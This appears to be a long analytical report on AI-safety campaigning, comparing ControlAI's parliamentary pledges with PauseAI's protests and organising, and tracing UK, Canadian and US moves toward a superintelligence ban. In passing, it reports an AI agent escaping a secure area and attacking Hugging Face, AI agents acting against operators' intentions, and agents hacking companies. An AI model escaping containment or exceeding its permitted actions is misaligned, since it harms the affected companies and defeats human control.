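It is doubtful that the result carries over to a halt. Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because they were cheap, easy to send and not obviously sensitive, and they leave open whether a lack of information is what holds back harder policies. Columbia Business School quotes Hjort as hoping that the findings will hold for climate change and pandemics. A mayor can order the letters without anyone else's vote and gets more tax revenue in return, whereas a legislator can't bring about a halt alone. She would suffer the political damage of voting for one herself, while everyone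 in the world would share whatever safety her vote added.

Technology companies also lobby legislators, whereas nobody lobbies against reminder letters. García Martínez quotes figures showing that Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, and adds that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Brazil's mayors heard about the letters from an association they trusted, and trials had measured the letters' effect. Legislators know that ControlAI is campaigning, and nobody can test the risk of extinction in a trial. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a review of the study, warns that officials become overloaded with information when many interested parties each bring them their own selection of evidence. That describes a legislator's position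 on AI much better than a mayor's at the convention.

Britain gives a more direct test, though not a controlled one. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, to back Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers almost certainly knew of the argument by then. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office months earlier, although that was before Burnham took over.

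Lawmakers who know of the risk can also favor measures other than a ban. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who speaks for ControlAI's campaign, shares its view of the danger and told Ahmed that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. But when asked what success would look like, she first named serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, which would mean more AI development. She then named official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails.

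It is also hard to tell how much of the legislators' interest comes from briefings. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress as other causes. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) connects the British and American bills with growing fear of systems that escape human control. News that an AI agent OpenAI was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 may have done much to spread that fear.

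### The legislator who agrees and does nothing

PauseAI raises the strongest objection to treating awareness as the first step. Da Rui and Fournes imagine an MEP whom a ControlAI expert briefs and convinces, but who does not act because no voter has asked her to. They call the briefing excellent, so a better one would not have helped.

They explain a lawmaker's caution with an example from finance, where Fournes used to work. Fund managers who lose money in a year when everyone does can blame the market and keep their clients, but they lose clients if they lose money alone. It is therefore safer for them to invest like everyone else, even when their own judgement is better. A politician who speaks early about extinction takes the same risk as a manager who invests differently, and a little pressure from an industry lobbyist is enough to make her reconsider.

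Saskia Bricmont, an MEP, agreed with PauseAI in Brussels but asked for more public support. She is the groups' real example of a lawmaker whom letters from voters might move. But she is one politician at one event, and asking for public support is also a polite way to decline, so her answer doesn't show that letters would have moved her. Brando Benifei, another MEP at the event, had helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament. He suggested extending the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development above certain capability thresholds. That would be a concrete step towards PauseAI's position, but he already worked on AI law, so suggesting it was probably easier for him than it would have been for most of his colleagues.

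An Australian volunteer's experience was closer to da Rui and Fournes's. At their first meeting with a politician's office, a staffer said that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. The volunteer found this hard to believe because polls showed that four in five Australians were concerned about AI's negative effects. They later concluded that being concerned is very different from contacting a politician.

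ControlAI would accept much of this. Miotti and colleagues say that governments will bear the costs of a ban only if pressure comes from many places, including voters. With $50 million a year, they hope to have 2 million supporters within a year. About 2% of their subscribers currently act on a given appeal, so with 2 million, about 40,000 people would act each time, or roughly 90 per House district. This is presumably too few for most members of Congress to notice, and ControlAI proposes to concentrate on a few states, perhaps those that decide presidential elections.

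It could also reply that colleagues, as well as voters, can make a politician feel safe. García Martínez found that MPs signed more readily once colleagues they trusted had done so. That fits the story of the fund manager, except that the reassurance comes from other politicians, whom a small staff can reach one at a time. Da Rui and Fournes want it to come from organised voters. Reassurance from colleagues is probably enough to get a legislator's signature, but it may not be enough to get a vote that would cost her region a large investment, since colleagues can't protect her seat.

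Some inactive legislators may not know what to do. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in the conversation. ControlAI can offer a draft bill, an amendment or a question to ask in a debate. A legislator who needed only that kind of help would not need the support of many voters to act.

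ControlAI is well placed to test how well briefings work on their own. If it ever has the staff to meet every member of Congress, it could brief them in random order and compare the public statements and votes of members it had briefed with those of members it had not yet briefed. If it also sent its email appeals to randomly chosen districts, it could learn whether a briefing has more effect when voters have written first.

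## What a legislator's pledge shows

The most visible product of ControlAI's briefings in Britain is a list of legislators who have signed its campaign statement. Each pledge is public and named, so anyone can count them. ControlAI's supporters treat the count as strong evidence that persuasion works. The strength of that evidence depends on what the legislators agreed to and what they did next.

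### The words they sign

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. In the first, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority. A legislator can agree that they said so while privately doubting that they are right. In the second, signatories praise specialised AI for helping growth and public services. The third, a warning about national and global security, is the only one in which they speak of danger in their own name. In the fourth, they ask the UK to deliver "on its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

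Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the Labour government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans. The government has still not introduced such a law, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). A Labour MP who signs is therefore asking the government to keep the party's manifesto promise, while an opposition MP is pointing out that the government hasn't kept it, as opposition MPs readily do on any subject.

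A legislator can sign the statement without wanting a halt. A government could satisfy it by requiring safety tests and incident reports while companies kept training more capable systems. ControlAI presumably chose a mild request because more people would agree to it. On the same page, it invites legislators to go further and sponsor a full bill, which it wrote with parliamentary lawyers' help and has presented to the Prime Minister's office.

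### The count

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 signatories on 5 May 2026. Of these, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. So about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, had signed. Nobody seems to have published a clearly higher total since.

About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. That is a high rate, but it covers only people who had agreed to a meeting, and those most hostile to the idea presumably hadn't. Meetings also can't account for all the signatures. ControlAI had held a little over 160, and even if all of them had been with undecided politicians, that rate would have produced only about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so signatories must have signed without a meeting or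 before theirs started, and may have known much less about the subject. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza and the co-author estimate that these won only five to ten of the signatures.

### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen to vary in method, size and political context. For each, they recorded how many people had signed up, how long this took, the staff involved and the campaign's advantages at launch. They also rated how much each campaign asked of those who signed. They concluded that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

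Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. They declare this as a conflict of interest, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. Their figures for ControlAI come from its own impact report, website and staff.

Three of the eight campaigns are the most useful comparisons. Zero Hour has sought support for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. The People's Pledge began in 2011 and demanded a referendum on the European Union. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask began in 2005 and called for a binding national climate law at a time when no country had one. The yearly rates in the table are each campaign's total number of MPs divided by its length in years.

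| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Time | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | Signed the statement | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Backed the bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 | 3 to 5 |
| Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 | 10 to 20 |

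ControlAI gained about 94 signatures a year from legislators of all kinds, twice Zero Hour's 45. That lead comes from peers and members of the devolved legislatures, since the two campaigns signed up MPs at about the same rate. The other two campaigns signed up MPs much faster. The claim about resources also looks doubtful, because Zero Hour had fewer people working on Parliament, though it also had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs.

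The study's percentages need a similar correction. Lgonza and the co-author put ControlAI's signatories at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, ahead of the 6.8% of councillors who signed a pledge from the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. They seem to have divided all 125 signatories by the roughly 1,400 members of the Commons and Lords, although 32 of the signatories sit elsewhere. The 93 who sit at Westminster make up about 6.6% of its members.

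In other ways the comparison is harsh on ControlAI. It uses well-known campaigns that had mostly succeeded. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act, adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge started with 61% of the public already in favour of a referendum. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Zero Hour's rate is also an average over more than five years, while ControlAI's covers only the period in which it was starting from nothing. Winning over 46 MPs and 79 other legislators to such an unfamiliar cause was a good result for three advisers, though not a record.

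The meaning of the signatures is harder to compare. MPs who joined the Big Ask signed an early day motion, a formal motion that any MP can sign and the Commons almost never debates. Lgonza and the co-author call this a low-commitment act in their text but rate the campaign's request as moderate to high in their table. They rate ControlAI's request as high. It deserves that rating because it associates an MP with talk of extinction, but hardly because it asks a government to carry out its own manifesto.

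The Big Ask still led to a law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. Within 18 months of the launch, the government had announced a climate bill, which became law in November 2008. The study attributes no legislation to Zero Hour, which had the support of 246 MPs and peers. The Big Ask had twice as many MPs, but it also had letters from constituents and a government that chose to adopt its policy.

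The People's Pledge, unlike the other two, offers evidence from how legislators voted. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs voted for a referendum against the instructions of their party's whips, the colleagues who enforce its line. Because an MP who does that puts a ministerial career at risk, their votes revealed more about their commitment than signatures could have. But the campaign had a sympathetic press and a long Eurosceptic tradition to draw on, and these MPs might have rebelled without the campaign.

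Signatories can also lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and only 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has partly protected itself against this by recruiting across parties and in the Lords, whose members don't face elections.

### Whom ministers meet

ControlAI briefs mostly backbench MPs and peers, while AI companies concentrate on ministers. Lgonza and a co-author searched official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and others who favour the technology, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held 314 of these meetings, about five a week. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone from outside industry had 28 combined.

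As the study acknowledges, this comparison covers only meetings with ministers, which the companies prefer and ControlAI hardly uses. ControlAI would look far better on meetings with ordinary MPs, but nobody has to disclose those. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies, and many of the 530 meetings may have been about investment or public services rather than safety. But ministers decide which bills the government supports, and few other bills become law, so if access affects their decisions, ControlAI is mostly getting pledges from the wrong people.

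### An off switch for emergencies

The campaign's first piece of legislation was an amendment known as NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who has signed the statement, tabled it on 18 March 2026, and ControlAI helped to write it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, ControlAI says it hopes the amendment could provide the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere.

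Eleven MPs sponsored NC12 with him, ranging from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. McDonnell and Swayne had both signed ControlAI's statement. Sponsoring an amendment takes more commitment than signing a statement, because an amendment has exact wording that ministers and companies can attack.

The Commons does not seem to have adopted the clause. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel encouraged the House of Lords to take the idea forward in the autumn, which he would hardly have needed to do if the clause were already in the bill. Peers were examining the bill in detail by 7 September, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026). Even if they add the clause, it won't halt AI development, because companies could train whatever they liked until something went badly wrong, and a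 minister would then have to recognise the emergency in time.

### Sobel's bill

Sobel had wanted more than an off switch for some time. In a December 2025 LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, he argued that the government's promised AI bill should make it illegal to pursue superintelligence. On 8 September 2026 he introduced his own bill to do that. ControlAI drafted the text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

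The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in the UK. According to Pinsent Masons, it covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Offenders could face large fines or prison. The bill also has clauses on monitoring and would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told MPs that Britain needed to "take back control", a slogan from the campaign to leave the EU, and he spoke mainly of sovereignty and national security.

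Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Bills introduced this way don't get priority for debating time, which goes to the private members' bills that do best in an annual ballot. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, bills without that priority seldom get any further. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness. Before introducing his, Sobel wrote that it might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but would compel the government to reckon with the threat.

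The more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham three days after this speech. They asked for his support and urged him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. According to Stan, they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

The letter is better evidence of support for a prohibition than the 125 signatures on the statement, because the letter's signatories asked for one. If they were all among the 93 people at Westminster who had signed the statement, then about three quarters of those 93 went from supporting regulation to supporting a ban within months, though the letter may also have attracted new supporters. Labour MPs who signed the letter were asking their own leader to adopt a policy the government did not support. The former ministers had less to lose, and so did the peers, who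 do not face election.

### The government's answer

The government rejected the bill but was also exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, knew about loss of control and still wanted Britain to keep developing advanced AI. In December 2025 he had told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) described a summer of incidents in which AI agents had done things their operators never intended. In the same statement, he wanted Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI".

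The Commons was due to consider the bill again on 13 November at its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles and can vote on them. There seems to be no account of such a debate, and it almost certainly didn't happen. The Commons takes private members' bills one after another on a Friday and stops in the afternoon, and UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists four other bills first that day, on housing, cancer, coastal health and gambling. When time runs out, the clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can block each one by calling "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) shows several bills blocked this way in a row, each put off to another Friday. Since the government opposed Sobel's bill, one of its whips would very probably have objected if nobody else did.

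MPs have probably not voted on a superintelligence ban. Nobody knows how many of the 46 would support one if their whips told them not to.

### Debates

Parliament has discussed the subject more often than it has legislated on it. On 10 December 2025 the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where MPs don't vote on policy. His motion was only that the House "has considered AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, 2025). He thanked PauseAI staff for helping him prepare, according to Westminster Brief. PauseAI can therefore claim some part in the debate, though Mohamed evidently wanted to hold it.

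In one of the Lords' two debates on superintelligence, on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a signatory, asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development on British soil and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). These requests go well beyond the statement he had signed. Fairfax had been interested in the subject since long before ControlAI existed, and told the House that he had first spoken about it there in his twenties. The debate took place in Grand Committee, where peers don't vote. In his reply, Lord Leong, a government whip, thanked the speakers and promised to write to any whose questions he had no time to answer (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

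Newspapers disagree about the date of the next important debate, which Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and another signatory, led in the Commons. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) gave the date as the evening of 26 October, while *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) gave it as Thursday 19 November. The November date is more likely to be right for the full debate. Davies calls it a Backbench Business debate, which means that MPs outside the government choose the subject. The main item in UK Parliament's *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* (2026) is a government bill on building safety, scheduled to last until seven in the evening. Lake may have had a half-hour slot at the end of that day, or may have lost it.

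Davies calls Lake's debate the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Davies must mean the first full debate, since Sobel had made his short speech there in September. Lake planned to ask for restrictions on developing superintelligence, binding rules for the most powerful systems and British leadership of an international effort. MPs can pass a motion in a backbench debate, but the government doesn't have to act on it.

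In September the Liberal Democrats, as a party, called for an international treaty to pause development, according to *Welsh MP warns AI future cannot be left to ‘cartel of tech billionaires’* (Mansfield, 2026). A party position counts for more than the signatures of the same number of MPs, because the leadership adopts it and opponents can hold the party to it. But the Liberal Democrats are in opposition, and there is no evidence of what part campaigners played in their decision.

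### The power to stop a model

A committee of MPs has asked for more than the statement but less than the ban. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. One is that nobody has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Others concern the lack of controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests new models, is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. The committee recommended closing every gap, which would mean giving a regulator the power to stop a dangerous model. It also called for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

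These proposals would make the "binding regulation" in ControlAI's statement more specific. They fall short of a halt, since a company whose model passed the regulator's tests could then build a stronger one. Pledges don't seem to have influenced the proposals much. At least one of the committee's 11 members, Chris Bloore, has signed ControlAI's statement. When the inquiry opened in October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) gave whistleblowers, resignations and warnings from security officials as the reasons for it.

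Signatories are much more common on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, where four of the 12 members have signed, including Sobel, the chair. Six days after he introduced his bill, the committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which is largely about discrimination, privacy and legal remedies. Those subjects are the committee's job, so covering them is no fault of the signatories. But this focus suggests that a legislator's post determines what they can do about AI more than their signature does.

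Burnham's position shifted on 30 November. When MPs questioned him, he quoted a letter that the AI Security Institute had just sent him, warning that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. He then set out four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers, checks by independent experts, and AI for good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides the transcript. Burnham attributed his new position to the institute, talks with other leaders, and conversations with people at the laboratories, including Anthropic, some of whom had told him that intervention was needed.

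None of the four principles is a ban. The third is about experts checking companies, not countries checking each other. The people Burnham named have access to ministers. His account gives no evidence that pressure from Parliament made him readier to listen, though it may have, as ControlAI could argue.

### Canada and the United States

A signature on ControlAI's Canadian statement shows more, because the statement asks for an international prohibition. A Canadian who signs it endorses roughly what British legislators endorsed only in the September letter. Martin Champoux's signature on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs is harder to interpret. It may commit the whole group, or it may show only that none of them objected. The campaign does not yet seem to have produced a bill.

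In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The bill would also halt work on the most advanced permitted systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval to deploy them. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

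This proposal is much closer to a halt than anything British legislators have signed, and it has almost no chance of passing a Republican Congress while President Trump resists further regulation. Sanders also wanted to make it an issue in the midterm elections, which were six weeks away. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

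The bill has met opposition that a campaign statement can avoid. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. AI already exceeds people at some mental tasks, so the ban's reach depends on how many abilities the definition covers and who decides. If officials interpreted it narrowly, the ban might begin too late. If they interpreted it broadly, it would outlaw products that millions of people use, and many who oppose superintelligence in principle would then have something to lose.

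ControlAI's part in the American bill is unclear. According to Pinsent Masons, it has said that it is working with legislators in other countries on bans like Sobel's, and it has briefed some members of Congress. That doesn't show that it persuaded Sanders or Casar, or wrote any of their bill. The supporters Cappelletti names are employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders had spoken on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation, so other campaigners were pressing for legislation at the same time.

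### Knowledge, reasons and costs

People use "political will" loosely to mean knowing about a risk, having a reason to act, and accepting the downsides of acting. A British pledge mainly measures whether legislators know about the risk. Most signatories signed after someone had explained the danger to them, and were willing to agree publicly that it was serious. Even this evidence needs some caution, because dozens signed without a briefing and the pledge's sentence on extinction only repeats what others have said.

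A pledge reveals little about whether a legislator has a reason to act. Fewer than one in twelve signatures resulted from voters' letters, by lgonza and the co-author's estimate, so the signatures are not a reliable measure of demand in the constituencies.

The statement provides almost no evidence of what its signatories would give up for a halt. The first ten ran a real risk of ridicule, but that risk must be small for the hundredth. Signatories don't agree to give up investment, tax revenue or a military advantage, and the statement's wording suggests that Britain can have both the benefits of AI and protection from its dangers. The September letter and the Sanders–Casar bill are better evidence, since people who sign them accept that somebody will have to stop building something. But neither has yet forced a legislator to choose between a halt and a data centre in their own region.

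A British legislator's signature counts as a public position under Post and colleagues' tests of commitment, but it is a mild one that most signatories could keep while voting against a ban. Committing staff and money would be stronger evidence, but ministers control both and have used them to test models and respond to incidents. Eighty-one Conservative MPs defied their whips in a vote on Europe within eight months of the People's Pledge's launch. The MPs who signed ControlAI's statement have not yet faced a comparable vote.

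## Protests and organised voters

PauseAI expects legislators who know about the danger to do little until voters give them a reason to act. Da Rui and Fournes describe briefings and draft bills as a product with hardly any demand. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who believes her briefing but does nothing. They then suppose that, for six months before the same briefing, many of her constituents had been telling her that they care about AI and will remember it at the next election. She could then defend acting on the briefing to her colleagues, and she might gain from doing so.

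Voters like these form a constituency, an organised group that politicians can see, count and expect to remember the issue at an election. Da Rui and Fournes think that unorganised worry puts almost no pressure on politicians, while the AI industry has the money to apply a great deal. They also want a constituency to hold politicians to their past statements, even when lobbyists object.

### Opinion and salience

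Polls found majorities in favour of restraining AI long before PauseAI's protests could draw large crowds. In 2023 a YouGov poll for ControlAI found that 60% of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% chose to keep the rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development to continue.

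These answers show less support for a halt than campaigners might hope. People who want companies to test their products, but don't want anyone to stop developing AI, would choose the rules in Gallup's question. The institute's 64% includes both people who would accept a convincing safety test and people who want a permanent ban. Neither question mentioned the jobs or investment that would be lost in a halt, or asked what should happen if China carried on. Both polls predate the warnings and incidents of 2026, which have probably increased support.

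Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. Gallup measures something close to it by asking about 1,000 Americans each month, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words. In 2025, at most about 1% named anything to do with technology. So although a large majority wanted AI under control, almost nobody considered it the country's main problem. A voter who names the cost of living might still vote against a politician over AI, but the low figure helps explain why a staffer in Australia could say that no constituent had ever raised the subject.

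The American midterms were a better sign of how much voters care about AI, because people voted against data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. That makes AI's physical presence an electoral issue, at least near proposed sites. The same voters may care much less about the prospect of extinction. Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

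PauseAI can succeed without making AI the top concern of most voters, because a few people who care intensely can influence a politician more than many who care slightly. The British chapter takes the American sugar lobby as its model. The lobby once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks with calls from people who thought their jobs were at risk. The chapter imagines having 10,000 dedicated volunteers, or about 15 for each seat in the Commons.

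The sugar workers were defending their own wages, though, while PauseAI asks people to give up their evenings to reduce a risk that everyone shares. It is easy to leave such work to others, as Benjamin Schmidt, who now co-leads PauseAI's German chapter, did for years. According to the Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), as a computer science student he thought that superintelligence was at least fifty years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they couldn't control, and that if someone did, other people would deal with it. He changed his mind after working with AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins, and gave up his doctorate to campaign. Da Rui and Fournes hope that recruitment will get easier once people see AI as a threat to themselves and not only to future generations.

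### What makes a movement count

Charles Tilly, an American sociologist, argued in *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004) that movements make an impression by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Marchers display worthiness by looking respectable or bringing clergy with them, unity by carrying matching banners and sharing chants, and commitment by turning out in bad weather. Numbers are measured by how many people march, sign or write.

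Da Rui and Fournes use this scheme to answer the worry that a flood of clumsy letters might put politicians off. They reply that the expert who gives the briefing makes the argument, and the letters only have to show that voters care. Letters do this better when there are many of them, they all ask for the same thing, and each one evidently took some effort. Experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person supply the worthiness.

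Da Rui and Fournes argue that a letter shows commitment because a busy person has found out whom to write to and thought about what to say. PauseAI's email tool, Activoice, weakens this argument by letting a supporter send a representative a personalised message in less than a minute. This should produce more messages, each showing less commitment. A legislator's staff will probably learn to recognise such emails and discount them, but a meeting with ten constituents is hard to discount.

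The campaigns are also still small. In PauseAI's first coordinated campaign, around an AI summit in India, twelve chapters generated thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. If "thousands" means fewer than ten thousand, that averages at most about 700 per country, or one or two for each member of a typical national parliament. The French chapter did better by targeting fewer people. During the campaign on jobs, it sent more than 1,000 emails to selected decision makers and held demonstrations in three cities at once.

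PauseAI has a harder time showing unity, because it shared its largest confirmed protest, the London march of February 2026, with another group. Its co-organiser was Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer reported that the marchers included illustrators who feared for their work and people worried about data centres' water use. One speaker talked mainly about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Fournes told the crowd that when people with such different concerns all say "slow down", it may be time to listen.

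A legislator could instead conclude that quite different things would satisfy these people. Da Rui and Fournes say that marchers who came because of present harms came to demand a pause "of their own accord" at the assembly that closed the day. People who had just spent an afternoon marching with PauseAI were likely to be sympathetic to it, so this is weak evidence about everyone else with those concerns. An Australian volunteer commenting on their appeal estimated that about half the people who join the group there care much less about extinction than about other complaints.

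### Organisers who train organisers

PauseAI can't afford to hire enough staff to build a constituency, so it wants its volunteers to recruit and train each other. A chapter leader's main task is to teach others to do the work and then help the best of them become leaders. Da Rui and Fournes trace the method to Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement this way. They contrast it with mobilising, in which a group brings people out for one event and does little to develop their skills.

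In Germany, a full-time volunteer looks for someone willing to lead a local group, travels to their city and helps with the leaflets and online publicity for a first event. If the event goes well, the group joins a monthly call with other local groups, and the national chapter suggests meeting topics. The chapter also tries to make sure the group can survive its leader's departure.

Keeping volunteers matters almost as much as finding them. PauseAI's early groups sometimes collapsed when one or two people left. In a hypothetical group where ten organisers each train one more every six months, and every new organiser does the same, there will be 160 after two years. If a third of all organisers leave in each half-year, the number grows by a third each time instead of doubling, and reaches only about 32.

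The best evidence for recruiting through friends comes from Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign in 1964 to register black voters in Mississippi. The sociologist Doug McAdam found in 1986 that applicants who went differed from those who withdrew mostly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, and less in the strength of their convictions. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause, so the study is good evidence about who follows through but weaker evidence about whether friends can interest people who have never thought about AI. PauseAI would need that kind of recruitment to grow rapidly.

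About eighty people from fifteen countries attended PauseAI's training conference in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks, some of them had founded a Belgian chapter and begun looking into lawsuits over governments' negligence on AI risk. Around 200 people apply to volunteer each month, more than the federation as a whole can take in. Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the money, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. That would be much faster than its growth so far, though it has never had much money.

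### Being ready for a crisis

Da Rui and Fournes expect growth to come partly in sudden jumps. They borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from Mark and Paul Engler, writers on protest, for a surge that draws far more people than a movement could normally turn out. Such surges pass quickly, so a movement that starts to organise only after the crisis will probably be too late. A movement that already has trained organisers, mailing lists and a clear demand can recruit some of the newcomers as members and press politicians while they are paying attention.

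By the summer of 2026, PauseAI had used an early version of its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. A much bigger test came in September, when Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Reports of AI agents hacking companies were already in the news. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days. Even 20,000 sign-ups would be a hundred times the number of people who apply to volunteer across the whole federation in a normal month, although signing up takes much less effort.

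PauseAI demonstrated outside Downing Street the following week and held a rally in Berlin, one of the first of its kind in Germany. But it was short of staff and money, so it had little of the standing capacity it considers essential when the surge came. Its supporters could fairly say that the opportunity came before anyone had funded the preparation. When Andy Burnham explained his new position in November, he did not mention protesters or letters from voters, though politicians rarely admit giving way to pressure.

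### The size of the protests

The protests have grown quickly from almost nothing. The table includes two events run by other groups because a politician watching the news might not tell the groups apart.

| Date | Event | Attendance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first protest | A handful |
| 2023 | First protest by PauseAI's British chapter, London | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI protest, London | A few dozen |
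| 28 February 2026 | March by PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at its peak |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen in San Francisco |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000, unconfirmed |
| 5 December 2026 | PauseAI's Swedish chapter, Stockholm | Several hundred |
| 5 December 2026 | March by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds |

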